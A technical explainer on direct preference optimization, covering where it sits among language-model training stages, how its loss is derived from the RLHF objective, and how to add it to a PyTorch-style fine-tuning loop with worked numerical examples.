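# Direct preference optimization (DPO) in the training of language models: at which stage it goes and how to add it to a training loop

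## Which training stages does a language model pass through?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the most successful way of fitting a model to people's preferences. Developers apply DPO late in training, to a model that already writes fluent text and usually follows instructions. Where it goes in the sequence depends on what the earlier stages have done to the model.

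### Next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. GPT-style models are transformers, neural networks in which each position in the text can draw on information from the positions before it. They do this through attention, which scores how relevant the other tokens are and takes more information from those with high scores. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) gives the example of the word "bank", where a nearby "river" shows which meaning is intended.

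*Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes a language model's output as a distribution over the vocabulary, with one probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

Training usually measures how wrong a prediction was with the cross-entropy loss. For a single token, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the text continues with "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. The loss is about 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01. The training program averages the loss over a batch of text, calculates how a small change in each of the model's weights would change the average, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The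 learning rate sets how large those moves are. Every later stage of training runs a version of this loop, with different data and often a different loss.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of that probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. DPO computes its loss from this sum, called the response log-probability.

### Pretraining and midtraining

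*Appendix A. Guest Lecture*, Liu's notes on a talk by DPO co-author Archit Sharma, lists the stages in order: pretraining, midtraining, supervised fine-tuning, and preference optimization. Many developers now add a final stage of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked.

Pretraining is by far the largest stage. The model trains on huge collections of ordinary text, with next-token cross-entropy as the loss on every token. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer at each position. The Olmo 3 family from the Allen Institute for AI is a convenient example because its developers published the data and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and other sources. The developers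 started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filtering cut these to 38.7 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion.

Midtraining comes next. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for an intermediate phase, smaller than pretraining and larger than what follows, with more specialized data such as code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text. Some general pretraining text stays in the mix, and the loss is usually still next-token prediction. *ReMiT* (2026) also characterizes midtraining by its learning rate, which in a typical schedule falls quickly from its plateau to nearly zero while the model trains on the better data.

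Midtraining is short but can change a model a great deal. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, under 2 percent of the pretraining amount. During this stage, the 7-billion-parameter model's average on a group of maths benchmarks rose from 23.5 to 59.8, and its coding average rose from 19.8 to 31.9.

Developers also have to teach the model to handle long documents, which they do later in training because using long sequences from the start would take too much compute. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, count this long-context extension as part of midtraining. Ettinger and colleagues treat it as a separate stage, of 50 billion tokens for the 7B model. They note that its position varies: it came before midtraining for the Llama 3.1 models, after midtraining for Qwen 2.5 and 3, and only after supervised fine-tuning for GLM 4.5.

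These stages produce the base model, and everything after it is post-training. The data used before and after this point can overlap. For example, the Olmo 3 developers included instruction data and worked reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for post-training.

### Supervised fine-tuning

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may answer it or produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, point out more generally that there are limits to what one can expect from a model trained only to predict the next word. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by training the model further on example prompts with good answers.

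Developers first need a format that shows who is speaking. According to the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, a base model has only a few special tokens, which open a sequence, end it or fill empty space in a batch. A chat template adds markers for where the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), the user's message and the assistant's answer begin and end.

Alpaca, an instruction-following model from early 2023, used an early prompt template, which Thomas (2025) reproduces in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 25*. The template opens with a sentence announcing an instruction, followed by headed fields for the instruction, an optional input and the response. Thomas observes that this layout suits a single request better than a conversation. Newer templates generally use dedicated tokens and allow many turns. Later stages, including DPO, normally keep the template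 used in SFT because the model has learned to associate the template's markers with the start and end of its own answers.

SFT uses the same cross-entropy loss as before, but the training code usually counts it only on the tokens of the answer and ignores it on the tokens of the prompt. The prompt still goes into the network, and the answer's probabilities still depend on it. According to a chapter summary from the publisher Manning, this masking is done "so the model learns responses rather than queries". Without the mask, a prompt of 900 tokens with an answer of 100 would mean that nine tenths of the loss came from predicting what the user wrote, which the model does not need to do in use.

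Olmo 3 Think is the version of Olmo 3 that generates long reasoning before it answers. The SFT set for its 7B model contains about 2.27 million examples in mathematics, code, science, chat, precise instruction following and safety. Other models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated most of the reasoning and answers. This stage produces an SFT checkpoint, a model that answers in the right format and generally in the style of its examples.

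### What a pair adds to an example

In SFT, the only way to mark an answer as good is to include it in the training data. Each example raises the probability of its answer and lowers the total probability of all the others, but it doesn't show which of the others are bad or what made the included answer good. If every example is correct, courteous and long-winded, the model learns to be all three.

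A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one chosen and one rejected. The answers often share much of their content, so the model learns from the differences between them. Rafailov and colleagues use programming to show why preferences are needed. A coding assistant should recognize common mistakes, which is a reason to keep them in the training text, but when it writes code it should favour good practice, which may be rare in that text. A pair can express this preference with a clean program as the chosen answer and one containing the common mistake as the rejected answer. Rafailov and colleagues also note that people can often judge which of two answers is better more easily than an expert can write a good one, so pairs are often easier to collect.

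In the training of Olmo 3, answers that no longer helped as examples to copy were still useful in preference pairs. More supervised training on reasoning written by a larger model, Qwen3 32B, made the SFT model worse. The developers then used the same sort of answers as the chosen half of pairs, with answers from a much weaker model, Qwen3 0.6B, as the rejected half. Training on these pairs raised the 7B model's score on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, from 57.6 to 62.7, though some other scores fell slightly.

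### The older recipe: RLHF in three steps

Before DPO, preference training generally meant RLHF, which Rafailov and colleagues summarize in three steps.

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on good answers. This is ordinary SFT.
2. Sample pairs of answers from the SFT model, have people mark the better one, and fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with an added output layer that gives a single score for a prompt and answer.
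3. Train the language model, now called the policy, by reinforcement learning to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The second step uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn scores into choice probabilities. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at σ(score of A − score of B), where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 percent. The reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability this formula assigns to the person's choice. This loss is again a cross-entropy, but over two options instead of a vocabulary.

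The third step typically uses proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO raises the probability of tokens in answers that did better than expected and lowers it for the others. PPO also clips the update, so that a single batch gives no incentive to move a token's probability far from its previous value. Separately, RLHF subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the SFT model. Without this penalty, the policy could start producing kinds of answers that the reward model wasn't trained on and can't score reliably, or it could collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers.

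OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, and people in its study preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The SFT and PPO stages also took little computation compared with pretraining. Türkoğlu quotes OpenAI's figures for its largest models: 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) for SFT and 60 for PPO, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. The bigger difficulties were that RLHF required training and running several models and generating new answers throughout, and that the procedure was often unstable.

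DPO replaces the second and third steps, reward modelling and PPO, with a single training step. It keeps the SFT step and still uses the preference pairs, but trains the policy on them directly, without a separate reward model. The loss compares the policy's log-probabilities for the responses with those of a frozen reference model, normally the SFT checkpoint. The policy doesn't generate any responses during training.

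The timing helped DPO spread. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most models called "aligned" had received only SFT. But people didn't find data and settings that made DPO work well until about that autumn.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Post-training now often ends with reinforcement learning that differs from RLHF mainly in where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model answers a problem and a program checks the result. For mathematics in Olmo 3, the checker compares the final answer with a known solution and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs a set of tests. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and the update weights each answer by its reward minus the average of the eight. If two of the eight are right,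 the average is 0.25, so the right answers get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight get the same reward, these differences are zero and the training code discards the answers. The Olmo developers also included general chat in this stage. No program can verify those answers, so another language model grades them.

DPO usually comes directly after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), starting from the SFT checkpoint, and before reinforcement learning if the pipeline includes it.

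### How large the stages are

The table follows the 7B version of Olmo 3 Think from raw text to finished model, with the figures that Ettinger and colleagues report.

| Stage | What goes in | What training optimizes | Amount | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, PDFs, code | Next-token loss | 5.9 trillion tokens | Pretrained checkpoint |
| Midtraining | Selected text, maths, code, some instructions | Next-token loss | 100 billion tokens | Midtrained checkpoint |
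| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with midtraining data | Next-token loss | 50 billion tokens | Base model |
| SFT | Prompts with reasoning and answers | Next-token loss on the answer | 45.4 billion tokens | SFT checkpoint |
| DPO | Prompts with a chosen and a rejected answer | Preference loss on the pair | 150,000 pairs | DPO checkpoint |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with a checker or grader | Reward of the model's own answers | 104,869 prompts | Final model |

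By the end of base training the model had processed about 6.05 trillion tokens, and SFT added less than 1 percent to that. The DPO set is smaller still. Each sequence in a pair could be at most about 16,000 tokens long, so the 150,000 pairs contain at most roughly 5 billion tokens, about a ninth of the SFT figure. The reinforcement learning row understates the size of that stage because it counts prompts and leaves out the answers the model generates. The reasoning models' answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, so eight answers to every prompt would come to over 8 billion tokens.

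These proportions are for a reasoning model. Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, which answers without the long reasoning, started from the Think version's SFT checkpoint. It then went through SFT on just 3.4 billion tokens, followed by DPO on a larger set of 260,000 pairs. The DPO set for the 32-billion-parameter Think model had 200,000 pairs.

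## What does the DPO loss compute, and why does it need a reference model?

For each preference pair, the DPO loss compares how far the policy's probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers have moved from the reference model's. The more the chosen answer has gained on the rejected one, the lower the loss. Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from the existing RLHF objective, which already included the reference model.

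### The objective DPO shares with RLHF

Let x be a prompt and y an answer. The policy π gives each possible answer a probability π(y|x), and the reference model gives the same answer a probability π_ref(y|x). A reward r(x, y) is a number that is higher for better answers. RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over the prompts in the dataset and the answers that the policy itself would write to them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here it is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers, with natural logarithms throughout. It is zero if each answer has the same probability under both models, and positive otherwise. The positive coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference.

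### The best policy for a given reward

Both terms are averages over the policy's answers, so they combine into one average, of r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Dividing by β and reversing the sign turns the problem into minimizing

average of log [ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)) ]

This would be a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator doesn't add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing the denominator by its total fixes that. The total is called the partition function:

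Z(x) = sum over all answers y of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

The quantity to minimize is now a true KL divergence minus log Z(x). Since Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy, only the divergence matters, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are identical. The best policy for the reward r is therefore

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Lambert describes this as the reference reweighted by reward. Suppose only three answers were possible, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, then divides the products by their sum to give 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With β = 10, the result is 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, which is close to the reference.

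Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it sums over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 answers of just ten tokens. RLHF avoids the sum by using PPO to move the policy towards the optimum step by step.

### From the reward to the loss

Rafailov and colleagues solved the same formula for the reward instead. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

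r(x, y) = β · log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers the chosen answer y_w (the winner) to the rejected answer y_l (the loser) with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Both answers belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same partition function term, β · log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it.

What remains is a formula for people's preferences that contains only the best policy and the reference. The final step is to put the model in training, π_θ, where θ stands for its weights, in the place of the best policy, and to look for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair, that means minimizing

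loss = −log σ( β · log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss from RLHF, with the reward model's score replaced by an implicit reward. An answer's implicit reward is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The loss is −log σ(margin), where the margin is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer.

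The term β · log Z(x) can be dropped because adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that any reward function can be put in the implicit form by adding a constant for each prompt, as long as the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero.

The derivation treats a whole answer as a single choice, while standard RLHF works token by token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and Park, 2024) derives DPO in the token-by-token setting as well.

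A more serious limit is that DPO and RLHF share an optimum only if the models involved can represent it. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens when they can't, assuming unlimited data. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the best policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes strictly better. If only the reward model is limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. The second case is plausible in practice, since OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT.

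Shi and colleagues found that RLHF can have an advantage when data is limited, even if both models are adequate. In the task they constructed, only k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least on the order of d/n, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity can reduce the error to roughly k · log(d)/n. The derivation shows that the two methods have the same target, but they may not get equally close to it with real models and data.

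### One pair worked through

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the loss can be computed from four numbers per pair, the response log-probabilities of both answers under both models. The example below uses β = 0.1.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference | −42 | −38 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −40 | −41 |
| Log-ratio (policy minus reference) | +2 | −3 |
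| Implicit reward (β × log-ratio) | +0.2 | −0.3 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.622, the implicit rewards predict a 62 percent chance that a person would prefer the chosen answer. The loss is −ln 0.622, or 0.474.

Before the first update, the policy is normally an exact copy of the reference, so every log-ratio and every margin is 0. Since σ(0) = 0.5, the loss for every pair is −ln 0.5 = ln 2 = 0.693, regardless of the answers or the value of β. If the first loss clearly differs from 0.693, the two models aren't giving the same log-probabilities, which in a standard set-up suggests a mistake.

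The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, which is 5 in the example. If the chosen answer's log-ratio were -1 and the rejected answer's were -6, the loss would still be 0.474, so the loss can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less probable. Each log-ratio is a sum over tokens and can grow with the length of the answer, so some developers divide it by length.

### What each update does

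The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. For one pair, with r̂ for the implicit reward and ∇ for "gradient of", it is

∇loss = −β · σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) · [ ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

Training moves the weights against the gradient, which cancels the minus sign at the front, so the update is in the direction of the bracketed expression. The first term in the bracket raises the probability of the chosen answer, moving the weights in the same direction as an SFT step on that answer. The second term is subtracted, so it lowers the probability of the rejected answer, like an SFT step in reverse.

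The factor in front, σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)), is a weight between 0 and 1 that equals σ(−margin). Lambert labels it "how wrong". It is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair the wrong way round and shrinks as the margin grows:

| Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.049 | 0.953 |
| −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| 0 (before the first update) | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 (the worked example) | 0.474 | 0.378 |
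| 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

Without the weight, training could keep lowering the log-probability of the rejected answer forever, because a log-probability has no lower limit. Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline, called unlikelihood, that simply raises the log-probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones. When they asked the resulting model to summarize forum posts, it produced long strings of the word "when".

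The reference model is frozen, so it affects the update only through the weight given to each pair. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, therefore call it a "data weight adjuster". For a given policy, a pair gets more weight if the reference favours the chosen answer and less if it favours the rejected one. They also point out that starting with identical policy and reference models has a drawback, because every pair then begins with a weight of 0.5 and early training hardly distinguishes between pairs.

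### What β controls

A higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Suppose people prefer y_w to y_l 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 1. To produce that margin, the two log-ratios must differ by 2 when β = 0.5, by 10 when β = 0.1, and by 100 when β = 0.01.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the policy's distance from the reference model as static in DPO, because the data and β together define the solution that training moves towards. In online reinforcement learning, the distance depends on the answers sampled during training. But in most datasets each pair has only one label, which amounts to a preference of 100 percent, so the loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. How far the policy moves therefore also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

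Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) tested lower values, which weaken the constraint to stay close to the reference model, on two 7-billion-parameter models. It used length-corrected scores from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. The model based on Mistral 7B rose from 14.03 at β = 0.1 to 16.25 at 0.01, then fell to 12.36 at 0.005. The other model, Tulu 2 7B, did best at 0.02, and its output degenerated at 0.005.

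### Why the reference is normally the SFT checkpoint

The main reason to do SFT before DPO is that the formula for the best policy multiplies the reference's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward, so an answer with a reference probability of zero would stay at zero. A language model never gives exactly zero, but a sensible answer can be so improbable under a poor reference that no reasonable reward would bring it into use. For example, at β = 0.1 one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's probability by e^10, about 22,000, relative to the others. That can make an answer common if the reference writes it once in a thousand attempts, but an answer that it would write once in 10^30 would still practically never appear. SFT makes good answers in the right format probable enough for the reweighting to work on them.

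The second reason is the data. The 2023 paper's procedure starts by sampling two answers to each prompt from the reference model and having people choose between them. These pairs record which answers people prefer among those the reference tends to give, which are the ones whose probabilities DPO will change. When developers use an existing dataset instead, the matching reference is the SFT model that produced its answers. If that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model on the chosen answers alone and using the result as the reference. This reduces the mismatch by making the dataset's answers more typical of the reference, but doesn't eliminate it.

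The choice also follows RLHF, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the usual one in practice.

The derivation specifies the reference model but not the policy's starting weights. Starting the policy from the reference is a practical choice. The policy then begins with zero KL divergence from the reference and already writes usable answers, and training only has to make the changes needed to fit the preferences. Developers could also start both models from a base model, but DPO would then have to work with whatever answers the base model assigns high probability to.

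### What happens with no reference, or a different one

Liu and colleagues also ran the loss without a reference, using β times the policy's own log-probability as the reward and tuning β separately for each version. Their Mistral model scored 7.57 after SFT, 12.84 with the reference-free loss and 16.25 with standard DPO. The reference-free version's answers were also about twice as long, averaging 745 against 359. So the preference pairs alone brought much of the gain, while the reference increased it and helped control length. Other methods without a reference, such as SimPO, have matched or beaten DPO in some tests, but they add other safeguards. SimPO divides the log-probability by length and requires a minimum margin.

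The reference can also keep the policy from making the chosen answer more probable than the rejected one. In the worked example, the reference made the rejected answer e^4, or about 55, times as probable as the chosen one. DPO rewards improvement relative to the reference, so the margin can be positive while the policy still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. Liu and colleagues saw this on held-out pairs. After DPO with β = 0.1, the Mistral model's implicit rewards ranked 71.8 percent of pairs correctly, but its plain probabilities ranked only 49.5 percent correctly, up from 43.5 percent before training. With β = 0.01, the two figures were 75.1 and 60.5 percent.

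Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call such pairs pessimistic and argue that DPO stops learning from them too soon. In their example, the log-probability of the chosen answer is 3 below that of the rejected one under the reference and 1 below under the policy. The policy still ranks the pair wrongly, but with β = 1 the pair's weight has already dropped to 0.119. With β = 0.1 the weight would be 0.45, so for small gaps the problem depends heavily on β. But pessimistic pairs are common. They made up about 45 percent of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, even with a reference that had already been through preference training.

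Their remedy, HyPO, treats the reference as neutral on these pairs and leaves the others unchanged. In the worked example, this would cut the margin from 0.5 to 0.1 and raise the weight from 0.378 to 0.475, so training would continue to push harder on the pair. In their experiments, HyPO's scores averaged 41.2 percent higher than DPO's in relative terms.

Another option is to use a better reference. Pan and colleagues ran preference training once, made the result the new reference, and then trained the original SFT model again on the same pairs. This added an average of 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, but required a second training run. Using a stronger model from elsewhere is less reliable. When Liu and colleagues used a stronger model from the same Mistral family as the reference, their Mistral model's best score rose from 16.25 to 20.25. With the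 same reference, Tulu 2 7B, which is based on Llama 2, reached only 7.85, below its score before DPO. With Llama 3 70B, a closer relative, as the reference, it reached 11.17, slightly above the 10.46 it reached with its own SFT checkpoint. These results cover only two starting models, but they suggest that a reference has to resemble the policy as well as be good. The SFT checkpoint automatically resembles the policy.

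### What the 2023 experiments found

The best-known test in the original paper was on summarizing Reddit posts. Rafailov and colleagues started from a version of GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, that had already undergone SFT on human-written summaries. They trained it further with DPO and, separately, with PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61 percent of the time and PPO's 57 percent, each at its best sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness in picking tokens). Further SFT on the chosen summaries alone did not significantly improve the SFT model, which suggests that the contrast with the rejected summaries mattered.

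The pairs in this test didn't fully meet the assumption about their source, because the summaries came from a different SFT model with similar training. DPO worked anyway, even though the researchers had barely tuned β. To check GPT-4's judgment, they asked people to compare DPO's summaries with PPO's, and people preferred DPO's 58 percent of the time. On news articles, which neither model had seen in this training, DPO won 36 percent of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26 percent.

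For dialogue, no SFT model was available, so the researchers used their fallback of fine-tuning a model, here Pythia-2.8B, on the chosen answers in a set of 170,000 conversations collected by Anthropic. They then ran DPO with that model as the reference. Among the methods that needed little enough compute for practical use, only DPO produced answers that GPT-4 preferred to the chosen answers in the test data.

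None of these models had more than 6 billion parameters, and a four-point lead in one summarization test is weak evidence that DPO is better than PPO. Developers have since used DPO on much larger models, including Llama 3 Instruct and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron 4. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning did slightly better than DPO in several later comparisons, some of which used the same data for both methods.

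## What changes in an existing fine-tuning loop?

To run DPO, a supervised fine-tuning program needs a data loader that supplies preference pairs, a function that computes response log-probabilities, a frozen copy of the starting model, and a different loss. Lambert notes that the loss fits into standard training code because the forward pass already produces all the numbers it needs except those from the reference model. The reference implementation from Rafailov and colleagues uses one script, `train.py`, for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

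### The loop before the change

The PyTorch-style pseudocode below shows an SFT loop. It leaves out reshaping, moving data to the GPU and the learning-rate schedule.

```python
model = load("base-model")
optimizer = AdamW(model.parameters(), lr=sft_lr)

for batch in sft_loader:
    logits = model(batch.input_ids, batch.attention_mask)
    loss = cross_entropy(
        logits[:, :-1],          # predictions from every position but the last
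        batch.labels[:, 1:],     # the tokens that actually came next
        ignore_index=-100)       # prompt and padding positions hold -100
    loss.backward()              # compute the gradients
    optimizer.step()             # move the weights
    optimizer.zero_grad()        # clear the gradients
```

The logits are raw scores for every vocabulary entry at every position, which softmax turns into probabilities. Sequences in a batch have different lengths, so the loader pads the shorter ones, and the attention mask marks which positions hold real text. The labels are a copy of the input tokens with −100 at the positions the loss should skip.

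Much of the fine-tuning program can stay the same. DPO uses the same network architecture and tokenizer, without the extra output layer that reward modelling adds. The optimizer can be the same type, but it starts with fresh state and normally a much lower learning rate. Checkpoints keep their format, so any program that loads the SFT model can load the DPO model. The training program only has to save the policy, because the reference is already on disk as the SFT checkpoint.

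### Loading pairs

Each record now holds a prompt and two answers. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for DPO in the open-source library TRL, gives this as the simplest example:

```python
{"prompt": "The sky is", "chosen": " blue.", "rejected": " green."}
```

The answers begin with a space because the program joins them directly to the prompt. TRL also accepts lists of chat messages in the three fields. It accepts records without a separate prompt if both answers include the full prompt, but Hugging Face recommends keeping the prompt separate.

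Other tools use different names for the same content. OpenAI's fields are `input`, `preferred_output` and `non_preferred_output`. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 403*, written for the company's training service Tinker, stores two completions, A and B, with a label of A, B or Tie. A tie has no chosen answer, so the standard loss can't use it. Converting a dataset usually only requires renaming fields, but it's worth reading a few converted records to make sure the better answer is under `chosen`.

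### Chat template and answer mask

The program then puts each prompt into the chat template from SFT, adds one of the answers, and records which tokens belong to the answer:

```python
def encode(prompt, answer):
    prompt_ids = tokenize(template(prompt))       # ends with the marker that opens the answer
    answer_ids = tokenize(answer + end_marker)    # the model must also learn to stop
    ids  = prompt_ids + answer_ids
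    mask = [0] * len(prompt_ids) + [1] * len(answer_ids)
    return ids, mask
```

It calls this function twice for each pair, once with the chosen answer and once with the rejected one. The loader pads the results, sets the mask to zero at the padded positions, and stacks all the chosen sequences above all the rejected ones. A batch of 8 pairs therefore contains 16 sequences.

Many SFT programs reduce padding by packing several short examples into one row. DPO needs a separate log-probability total for each answer, so the developer has to either turn packing off or rewrite the summing code to keep the totals separate. The loader also has to keep the two answers in a pair together when it shuffles the data or splits a batch between GPUs.

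### From logits to a response log-probability

SFT needs only the average loss over a batch. DPO needs a separate response log-probability for each answer:

```python
def response_logprob(model, batch):
    logits = model(batch.input_ids, batch.attention_mask)
    logps  = log_softmax(logits[:, :-1].float(), dim=-1)   # drop the last position
    nxt    = batch.input_ids[:, 1:]                        # drop the first token
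    token_logps = logps.gather(-1, nxt.unsqueeze(-1)).squeeze(-1)
    return (token_logps * batch.mask[:, 1:]).sum(-1)       # answer tokens only
```

The model's output at each position is a prediction of the next token, so the code has to shift the outputs and tokens by one to line them up. `gather` then picks, from the whole vocabulary, the log-probability of the token that actually came next. The mask moves along with the tokens. Suppose the answer is "Paris.", which takes three tokens including the end marker:

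| Token | Position of the prediction | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Last token of the prompt | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| . | "Paris" | 0.2 | −1.609 |
| End marker | "." | 0.1 | −2.303 |
| Whole answer | | 0.01 | −4.61 |

The function returns the sum, −4.61. The existing SFT code can be used to check this result. For this example, it would return an average loss per token of 1.535. Multiplying that by three tokens and reversing the sign gives −4.61 again. If the two results differ, the mask or the shift is probably wrong.

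NVIDIA's post-training library uses the same shift and lookup in *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions*. It also converts the logits to 32-bit numbers first, as `.float()` does above. This matters because DPO subtracts large numbers that are nearly equal. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, values around −400 are 2 apart. The log-ratios in the previous section's worked example were only +2 and −3, so rounding to bfloat16 could erase much of the signal.

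*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives a similar function that looks up the log-probabilities with the labels instead of the input tokens. The labels are −100 at prompt positions, which isn't a valid vocabulary index, so PyTorch stops with an error. Replacing −100 with 0 before the lookup fixes this, since the mask discards those positions anyway.

### The DPO loop

With these parts in place, the loop becomes:

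```python
policy = load("sft-checkpoint", dropout=0)
ref    = load("sft-checkpoint", dropout=0)        # a real second copy
ref.requires_grad_(False)                         # frozen
optimizer = AdamW(policy.parameters(), lr=dpo_lr) # the policy's weights only

for batch in pair_loader:                 # B chosen sequences, then B rejected
    pi = response_logprob(policy, batch)  # 2B numbers
    with torch.no_grad():                 # no gradients for the reference
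        rf = response_logprob(ref, batch)

    reward = beta * (pi - rf)             # implicit rewards
    chosen, rejected = reward.chunk(2)    # first half, second half
    margin = chosen - rejected
    loss = -logsigmoid(margin).mean()

    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()
    optimizer.zero_grad()
```

The last three lines are the same as in SFT. PyTorch computes the gradient from the loss, so nobody has to code the gradient formula from the previous section. The built-in `logsigmoid` is better than taking the logarithm of a sigmoid, because at a very negative margin the sigmoid rounds to zero and its logarithm is minus infinity.

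In an appendix to the original paper, Rafailov and colleagues give a loss function that does the same calculation in a slightly different order. It subtracts the rejected response's log-probability from the chosen response's for each model, then subtracts the reference model's difference from the policy's. It also returns the implicit rewards for logging, detached so that they don't affect the gradients.

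The loss function in "Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" takes a list of answers and a separate list of which answers form pairs, so one answer can belong to several pairs. One of the paper's experiments uses four sampled answers per prompt and all six possible pairs. The model being trained and the reference model then each process four sequences per prompt, instead of the twelve needed if each pair were processed separately.

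The reference model's log-probabilities never change during training, so a program can compute them once in advance and store them. *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, the Allen Institute for AI's guide to its training script, describes this approach. The script computes the log-probabilities for the whole dataset, then removes the reference model from memory. This computation delays the first training loss.

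### Tests before a long run

The quickest test is to run one batch before any update and check that the loss is 0.693 and the margins are 0. Differences in numerical precision or batch shape can cause tiny deviations, but not a first loss of 0.75. In TRL, this test needs `logging_steps=1` because the library reports averages over ten steps by default.

The accuracy metric can look alarmingly low at this point. It is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward, so it is 0 percent if all pairs are exactly tied and around 50 percent if rounding breaks the ties at random.

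This test reveals only differences between the two models, such as a reference loaded from the wrong checkpoint. A bad mask, the wrong template or swapped answers affect both models equally, so the loss is still 0.693.

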